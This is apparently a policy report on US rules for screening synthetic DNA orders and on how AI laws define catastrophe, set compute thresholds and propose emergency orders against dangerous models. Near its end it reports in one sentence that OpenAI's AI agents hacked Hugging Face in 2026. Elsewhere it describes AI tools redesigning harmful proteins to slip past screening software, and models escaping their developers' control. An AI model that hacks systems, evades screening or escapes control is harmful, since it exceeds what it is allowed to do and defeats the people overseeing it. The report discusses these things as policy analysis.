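The supplier also checks the customer. It confirms the person's identity, looks for warning signs such as an odd payment method, and asks anyone who orders part of a dangerous organism to show a legitimate need for it. It then fulfils, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. The customer check matters as much as the screening software, because vaccine researchers need many of the same genes an attacker would want.

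### Warnings by demonstration

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, in New York, made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) points out that the result did not surprise specialists, because they had known since 1981 that a DNA copy of the polio genome was infectious. But the Stony Brook team started from published data and mail-order DNA instead of a real virus, as the earlier work had.

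The experiment was a narrow threat estimate because it showed that experts could make one small virus, but not how many other people could do the same or would want to.

DNA suppliers acted on screening before the government did. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the company Blue Heron Biotech tested software that compared orders with the genomes of listed pathogens. Suppliers wanted to prevent a disaster that would ruin their market and to head off bad laws. In 2004 Congress set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without permission. It defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the much milder virus in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

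In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and a London home address to buy a fragment of smallpox DNA. The fragment was harmless and only 78 letters long, about 0.04% of the genome. The purchase was better evidence about the suppliers' checks than about the danger of an attack, but it led to calls for regulation.

The suppliers then disagreed about how much checking to pay for. In 2009 two of the largest proposed comparing orders fully automatically with a regularly updated list of worrying sequences, which was quicker and cheaper than expert review but less thorough. Critics objected, and the companies dropped the idea within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to have experts review suspicious matches.

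The US health department published its own guidance in October 2010. It asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to screen every order and verify every customer, but it was voluntary and covered only organisms already on official lists. Relying on lists had a good scientific basis, because the National Academies had just concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. Sceptics doubted that cheap DNA had increased the threat much, because an attacker would still need tacit knowledge.

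### The bird flu papers

In 2011 a dispute began over information rather than materials. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

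The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In December 2011 the board advised the authors and journals to leave out key details. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

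The NSABB changed its position at the end of March 2012. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

One reason the NSABB reversed its position and recommended publishing the H5N1 studies was that the revised papers did not seem to give anyone an immediate means of causing harm. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air. Another reason, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, was new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his team had been able to explain how few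 changes a key protein in circulating viruses would need.

Kawaoka's point could support either side. If natural viruses need only a few mutations to spread between mammals, an attacker has less work to do, but a natural pandemic is also more likely and surveillance more valuable. The board gave more weight to surveillance, while accepting, as MDedge reports, that the papers still raised concerns about misuse. It gave no probability of misuse in December or March, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reversal came from a lower estimate of the danger and how much from a higher estimate of the benefit.

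Both papers appeared by the end of June, and no one is known to have misused them. That is only weak evidence that the board was right, since few people could have used the information. Publication, like the release of an AI model's weights, cannot be undone. Once the sequence of a dangerous virus is public, a supplier's refusal to make it is one of the few controls left.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

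In 2017 it emerged that the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Scientists had thought the virus was too large to make this way. Horsepox was not on the official lists, but its similarity to smallpox led officials to ask whether the 2010 guidance was strict enough. They began a review in 2018, let it lapse and restarted it in 2020. In October 2023 the health department issued broader guidance that also covered shorter sequences, RNA, and harmful genes from unlisted organisms.

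The horsepox work led to tighter guidance, but concern about AI led officials to attach a penalty. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI that called the combination of AI and biotechnology a pressing security risk and told officials to make screening a condition of federal research funding. The resulting 2024 framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance, starting in April 2025, with stricter checks from October 2026. Two agencies were supposed to develop standards and tests for the suppliers, but had not done so when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

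On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues read the order as cancelling it, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the framework as still in force. As late as October 2026, Ram expected suppliers to face the stricter checks that month without the guidance officials had promised.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter rule, which takes full effect in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers instead of letting them vouch for themselves. Scientists who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and a single violation can count against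 their whole university.

The table compares the main American measures.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks the suppliers | Benchtop DNA machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody | Nobody | Not covered |
| 2024 framework | Federally funded buyers | The suppliers themselves | Covers sales |
| November 2026 policy | Federally funded buyers | NIST | Covers sales and use |
| Senate bill | All suppliers that sell to people in the United States | Auditors, with surprise tests | Covers makers and resellers |

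### The Senate bill

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January and announced it on 4 February. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules that require suppliers to screen both sequences and customers. The department would keep a list of dangerous sequences and review the rules at least every two years. Suppliers would also have to share some information, with customers' privacy protected, so that someone could notice a suspicious order split across several companies.

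The bill does not mention AI. Its sponsors argue that DNA synthesis and the design of new sequences are both becoming easier, which "may increase the risk" of new pathogens. They give no estimate of that risk and describe screening as a stopgap until the government has a wider biosecurity strategy.

A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. The European Union is considering a similar law with penalties of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The European maximum would be higher for any company with revenue above $15 million.

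The Senate bill went to the commerce committee, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, followed at the end of August. Neither had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and enact the result early in its next term. No vote had been reported by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. The House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act in July, but that bill deals with technical standards and would not make screening compulsory.

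### What the AI executives signed

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the open letter of 4 June, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo.

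The letter's firmest claim about AI is that models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Written tests support this, but in Active Site's trial, novices with chatbots completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. The signatories acknowledge that the evidence about present threats is "genuinely mixed" and say only that there is "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have stopped attackers. This is a fair summary, though such a modest claim would be hard to disprove.

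Some of the coverage was much less careful. *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ran under a headline in which the executives warned that AI was making it "too easy to design and create bioweapons". The title of The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* makes a claim that is not in the letter. Wormuth, who heads NTI and signed the letter, also went further, writing that AI was sharing lessons that researchers would once have needed years in a laboratory to learn. The 2025 trial gives little support for that, although newer models may do better.

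The signatories also claim that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know investigators can trace an order. Aum was reportedly reluctant to order dangerous organisms from legitimate suppliers, which is some evidence for this, but only from one case.

### Agreement without agreement about AI

The letter says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and the list of signatories supports this claim. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on marginal risk from open models and co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside executives who expect AI to transform the world. Epstein and colleagues describe some people who see a moderate risk and mainly want to protect the DNA industry from liability, and others who fear an engineered pandemic, but both groups can want the same rule.

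Unlike a chatbot filter, screening of synthetic DNA orders would have some value even if AI added no risk, because it can also stop someone who learned biology at university.

In Righetti's model of lone attackers, expected deaths are 2,000 a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. At the value he puts on a life, these are equivalent to $17.5 billion and $122.5 billion. If universal screening cost $100 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one in 175 of the deaths without AI help, or about one in 1,200 with it. People should therefore support screening whether they think AI adds nothing to the threat or accept the whole AI scenario, unless they think screening hardly works.

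People who doubt the threat of bioterrorism itself are not part of this agreement. If the estimate without AI is 100 times too high, screening would have to prevent 57% of the deaths to be worth the same $100 million. Some of these sceptics call screening requirements largely performative because research institutions already have safety rules.

Screening DNA orders limits attackers by controlling a material, as guarding enriched uranium does, but it is much easier to get around. Many companies make DNA, and an attacker may be able to get a pathogen without ordering any. Screening would not have stopped the anthrax letters if the Justice Department is right that Bruce Ivins took the spores from his own laboratory. It mainly defends against someone who wants a virus and has no access to a sample.

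### Orders that escape the checks

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), published by ARI, an advocacy group that favours mandatory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the estimate doesn't imply that screening would stop 80% of them.

The November policy only partly closes this gap. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded institutions make up roughly three-quarters of American customers. But a lone attacker is more likely to be among the rest. The policy will protect against attackers outside these institutions only if suppliers choose to apply the same checks to every customer, and a company with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

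Some orders also get past suppliers that do screen. In a test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised DNA from which a specialist could have reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium said its members had followed their procedures and called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The objection is reasonable, since a customer without such an affiliation might have had more trouble. But even on the consortium's account, an insider at a well-known laboratory could have obtained the DNA.

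In 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. The team helped write a patch, and the patched software caught all but 3% of the test orders. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the methods the team tried.

Monrad and colleagues (2026), who fund work on screening, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory methods and AI agents have made some current checks inadequate on their own, and that screening may eventually prove less robust than they had hoped. They want more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and 90% of companies to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both goals were only just met, and independently of each other, a dangerous order sent to a random company would still get through about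 28% of the time. Screening can deter people even at that rate, because a refusal can lead to a call to the FBI, provided they can't tell which companies are lax. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies to keep some uncertainty about who screens.

American rules also reach some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that making screening a condition of access to its market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. A foreign supplier with no American customers would have no reason to follow American law. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, and it has no national screening rules, although some of its largest suppliers, such as BGI, have joined the IGSC. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary.

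Benchtop machines let laboratories make their own DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Under the November policy, a machine must not run any job unless approved screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline work. This should help if the software is hard to tamper with. But the requirement applies only to machines bought with federal research money, and Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing such machines.

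### Who bears the cost

Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest, but suppliers that screen have to compete with others that do not, which is why some of them want a law requiring it. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier's chief executive argues for one federal standard rather than differing state rules. When the government asked for comments in 2020, companies said that screening had become a larger share of their costs because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of experts did not.

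A mandate could also help large suppliers by burdening small ones. Free screening software reduces this risk, though a small company still needs someone who can judge an ambiguous result. For scientists, the main burdens are delay and paperwork. The Senate bill would allow faster review for universities with good records and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. These provisions would make the law much easier to comply with, but faster review for trusted institutions again leaves a gap that insiders could exploit.

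The AI executives who signed are asking for duties that would fall on another industry. ChinaTalk counts this as an advantage, since screening would put little burden on AI developers. But it also makes the signatures poor evidence of how worried the executives are. Amodei gave stronger evidence the same month when he called for mandatory tests of AI models, which would cost his own company money.

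This objection is not a good reason to reject the proposal, since DNA suppliers also signed the letter and governments were discussing screening long before chatbots existed. It would be stronger if AI companies later cited DNA screening as a reason not to put safeguards on their models. The specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a large reduction in risk from screening combined with model safeguards, so their estimate does not show that screening alone would be enough.

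## Definitions of catastrophe and thresholds in AI law

AI laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers have legal duties, based on how much computation they use to train a model. They also use numbers to define a catastrophe, which in California and New York means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators do not seem to have published an explanation of how they arrived at any of these figures, and neither state's law puts a number on how likely a catastrophe must be. In 2026 members of Congress proposed letting the government halt a dangerous model, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

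### What each measure requires

Compute thresholds count all the arithmetic operations in a training run. A cluster of computers that performs 10^20 operations a second takes about 12 days to reach 10^26, the figure in most American measures. (The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes one threshold as operations "per second", but that would measure a machine's speed.)

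| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order | Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if mainly on biological data | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Take reasonable measures against critical harm, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor | Vetoed September 2024 |
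| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
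| New York RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass audits, obey emergency orders | Bill in the US House |

President Biden's order was mainly a way to gather information. It required companies to disclose their safety test results but did not stop them from releasing a model that did badly.

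SB 1047 would have gone much further by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and a year later signed SB 53, which doesn't set a safety standard. It requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to do what they said. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

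New York also softened its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the thresholds now match California's. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter in places, requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of the office's costs.

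The EU's threshold is more flexible. A developer can argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the Act. Those who sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Neither the Act nor the code sets a threshold for deaths.

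### What counts as a catastrophe

The state laws require more than a large number of casualties for an incident to be catastrophic. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law requires both the casualties and the model's conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if either were enough.

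Serious injuries count as much as deaths. If a model had given expert help with the Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 people, the attack would probably have crossed the casualty threshold because of the number of people injured. The anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 ill, would not have. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each, the thefts would total $2 billion, but none would count as a catastrophe because each is a separate incident.

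Both laws include a version of the marginal-risk test. Developers can disregard information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The comparison is with sources such as textbooks and search engines, so the baseline does not rise as new models make more information available.

In the state laws, the definition of catastrophe determines which risks a safety framework must cover and which harms a company must report, but whether a company has to write a framework depends on its compute and revenue. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds, so two companies can follow the same law while tolerating very different risks.

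### Where the numbers came from

Biden's order did not explain its thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations, which were to apply only until the Commerce Department could set better ones. Public estimates at the time put the training compute of GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. On those estimates, the order's main threshold would cover the next generation of models but not the current one, while the EU's lower threshold would also cover GPT-4. The EU Act describes compute as an approximation of what a model can do and lets the Commission change the threshold, but it doesn't explain how the number was chosen either.

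Later legislators mostly copied these figures. SB 1047 used the order's 10^26, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act kept it. The California committee credits SB 1047, the EU Act and a working group that Newsom appointed after his veto. The working group thought it more important that governments be able to change the numbers and stop using compute altogether if a better measure came along.

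SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number and set its financial threshold at $500 million. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the casualty threshold as more than 100 people, but by September 2025 it was more than 50. This change widened the definition, while most other changes to the bill in that period narrowed it. New York also started at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced that figure with California's.

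The definition's thresholds for deaths and financial damage aren't equivalent. At the $8.75 million that Righetti's model of lone attackers assigns to a life, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $440 million, less than half the financial threshold. The definition also covers much smaller events than two of the published forecasts do. Righetti's epidemics kill more than 10,000 people, 200 times the legal threshold, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about events that kill 100,000. Neither gives the probability of an incident that kills 60 people. The Belfer Center's predictions about the first major AI-enabled attack use almost the same threshold as the laws, but they don't include the probability of an attack.

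A low threshold makes sense for reporting rules, because regulators can learn from smaller incidents before a large one happens. The federal proposals would make it grounds for halting a model that millions of people use, which is harder to defend.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A great practical advantage of compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and experts may then disagree about the results. LawAI, a legal research group, called compute an "excellent initial filter" in comments to the California working group and recommended combining it with capability tests.

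The filter can miss dangerous models in several ways. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same gap because it covers only models trained on a broad range of data and designed for general use. A model built solely to design proteins would fall outside the law however much computation was used to train it. Biden's order had a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than the general one, but none of the later American measures in the table has anything similar.

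General models can also fall below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations. If he counted operations as the state laws do, including any later fine-tuning, most of those models were not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the law would not require it to publish a safety report for each of the others. It has published such reports voluntarily.

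The gap is likely to widen as training methods improve. If developers need two-thirds less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that required 10^26 operations in 2023 would require about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, less than half the EU's threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the state laws do not expressly count the computation that went into the large one.

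From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and can propose criteria based on what models can do, but the legislature would have to pass any changes. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement is worse because the bill would only let the official who reviews the threshold raise it. That official, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have to consider gains in efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower the threshold.

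Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), recommended a threshold of 10^25 for federal law and suggested that a capability test might have to replace it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10^25 is the better number for now. The framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

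Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but a revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act's fuller duties apply only to companies with both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. A start-up that spent $3 billion but had no revenue would escape those duties, whereas Anthropic's version would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

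### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophe is close to California's, but the weapons clause adds cyber weapons and replaces expert-level help with help that is "not publicly available". If a free open-weight model already gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available. That might bring back the rising baseline that California's wording avoids, although the FRONTIER Act also has California's exclusion.

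The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk instead of the harm. A catastrophic risk only has to be "foreseeable and material". Suppose tests showed a new model could help novices start an epidemic within a year or two. Under a literal reading of the bill, the risk would be present as soon as novices could use the model, so the secretary could act without evidence that anyone was planning an attack. A court might read the bill more narrowly, because people normally use "imminent" for something about to happen.

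The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it. Except to bring constitutional claims, the company could not go to court until a final order replaced the provisional one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on current facts. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office emphasises that the secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed.

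The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Of the measures here, this one comes closest to the standard formula for risk, probability multiplied by harm. At Righetti's values, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do about $22 trillion of harm. A model that brought $22 billion of benefits a year would therefore pass only if it added less than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of such an epidemic. But specialists' forecasts of epidemics vary so widely that two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

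### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a private draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

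A judge is a useful check on officials who might exaggerate a threat or use one as a pretext. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval for any suspension. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official might still avoid the Act's procedures by giving a different national security reason.

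Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with their Democratic colleague Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send in government auditors. The negotiators had also discussed using the federal courts to block an unsafe model. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

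The table compares how likely and how imminent the harm must be under each proposal, including the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), that act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown once a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents.

| Proposal | How likely | How near | Who decides |
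|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Foreseeable and material, with no figure | The risk is "present or impending" | Commerce secretary, with later court review |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, with no figure | Near-term | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Senate talks | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The incident has happened | The incident has happened | Homeland security secretary |

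None of the proposals distinguishes a 1% risk from a 50% risk. They also treat a 1% chance of killing 60 people (0.6 expected deaths) the same as a 1% chance of killing a million (10,000 expected deaths). Officials need some freedom to judge cases that legislators can't foresee, but this wording would let one secretary act on almost any worrying test result and another wait for the police to find a plot.

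The requirement of near-term harm could be a serious obstacle to government action against AI models that help people make biological weapons. In Righetti's model, most science graduates who succeed in making a virus have spent a year or more trying. If a judge took "near-term" to mean within weeks, the government could rarely act against an AI model that helps with such a project. By the time an attack was near, the AI model would already have given most of its help. The wording suits cyberattacks better, because an attacker may need only hours. For open-weight models, an order would have to come before release to be of much use.

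### Prospects in Congress

Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the DNA screening bill, it will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

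The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors have the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. One national rule would be easier for companies to follow, but if its threshold were too high, states could no longer correct the mistake.

The Senate talks stalled in September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that he was frustrated and that there was no bipartisan agreement yet. Newsquawk, summarising a Punchbowl report, attributes a delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The reported dispute was over whether the law should only require companies to disclose risks or also let the Commerce Department seek orders against them. After the November elections, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground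 on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants government standards and independent audits before developers release the most dangerous models, MeriTalk reported in October. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

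A veto is a real possibility. In September Trump said existing powers were adequate. That month the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with him that relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as safety assessments by auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He might accept a narrow law on catastrophic risk, but he has not promised to sign one.

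### Whether the industry's warnings are self-serving

Trump made his sharpest attack on the warnings about AI on 14 September, two days after Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

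SB 53 partly fits the reasonable suspicion that executives ask for rules because they expect to benefit from them. Strict rules can hurt small rivals more, and a company that helps draft a law can steer it towards things it already does. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the New York legislature's findings acknowledge that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But SB 53 places few duties on developers with revenue below $500 million, so it does little to hold back small competitors. Several technology trade groups also opposed it or demanded changes.

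Anthropic's federal proposals are mixed evidence of self-interest. Its recommended compute threshold would cover more of its own models than the FRONTIER Act's, and it wants the law to require outside evaluation. But its draft bill would make it harder for the government to repeat the order that shut down two of its products, and would override some state laws. In June, Anthropic listed court enforcement as one of several possible safeguards against overreach, while the draft now makes it the only way to halt a model. There are good reasons to involve a judge, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in that choice.

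Distrust of AI companies can also be a reason for stricter rules. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The signatories think companies have hidden too much about their models to be trusted with the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the same conclusion from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy. Someone who believes that executives exaggerate the danger to win favourable laws should want officials to make their own estimates, which would require access to the companies' models and test results.

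### Whether to wait for proof

The other main objection is that legislation is premature. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that Congress could not rush it. Baker Botts points out that, according to the leading companies' disclosures, no incident has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Newsom argued more carefully in his veto message. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

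The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT had been public for about four years by the end of 2026, and at 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe is compatible with an annual probability as high as 53%. Models have also improved so much that the early years provide little evidence about the current models.

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, argues that Congress mistakenly waited for documented harm from social media and is now repeating that mistake with AI. He was one of 107 House Democrats who asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, because the harms of social media built up gradually and legislators could have acted at many points. They might have no second chance after an epidemic, which strengthens the case for acting early, but there is also less evidence to guide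 the design of a rule.

The California committee quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on this "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. How much evidence a legislator should want depends on what the law would do. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a large developer little, so a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to justify it. An order that takes a widely used model away from hospitals and businesses for 45 days needs a much better reason.

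Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence before an attack. California's first public summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later. But under both laws, developers must report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Even if that counted as a loss of control, it would not have been reportable on that ground unless someone had been hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition in both cases, so the government would learn of a theft in time to prepare for what the thief might do.
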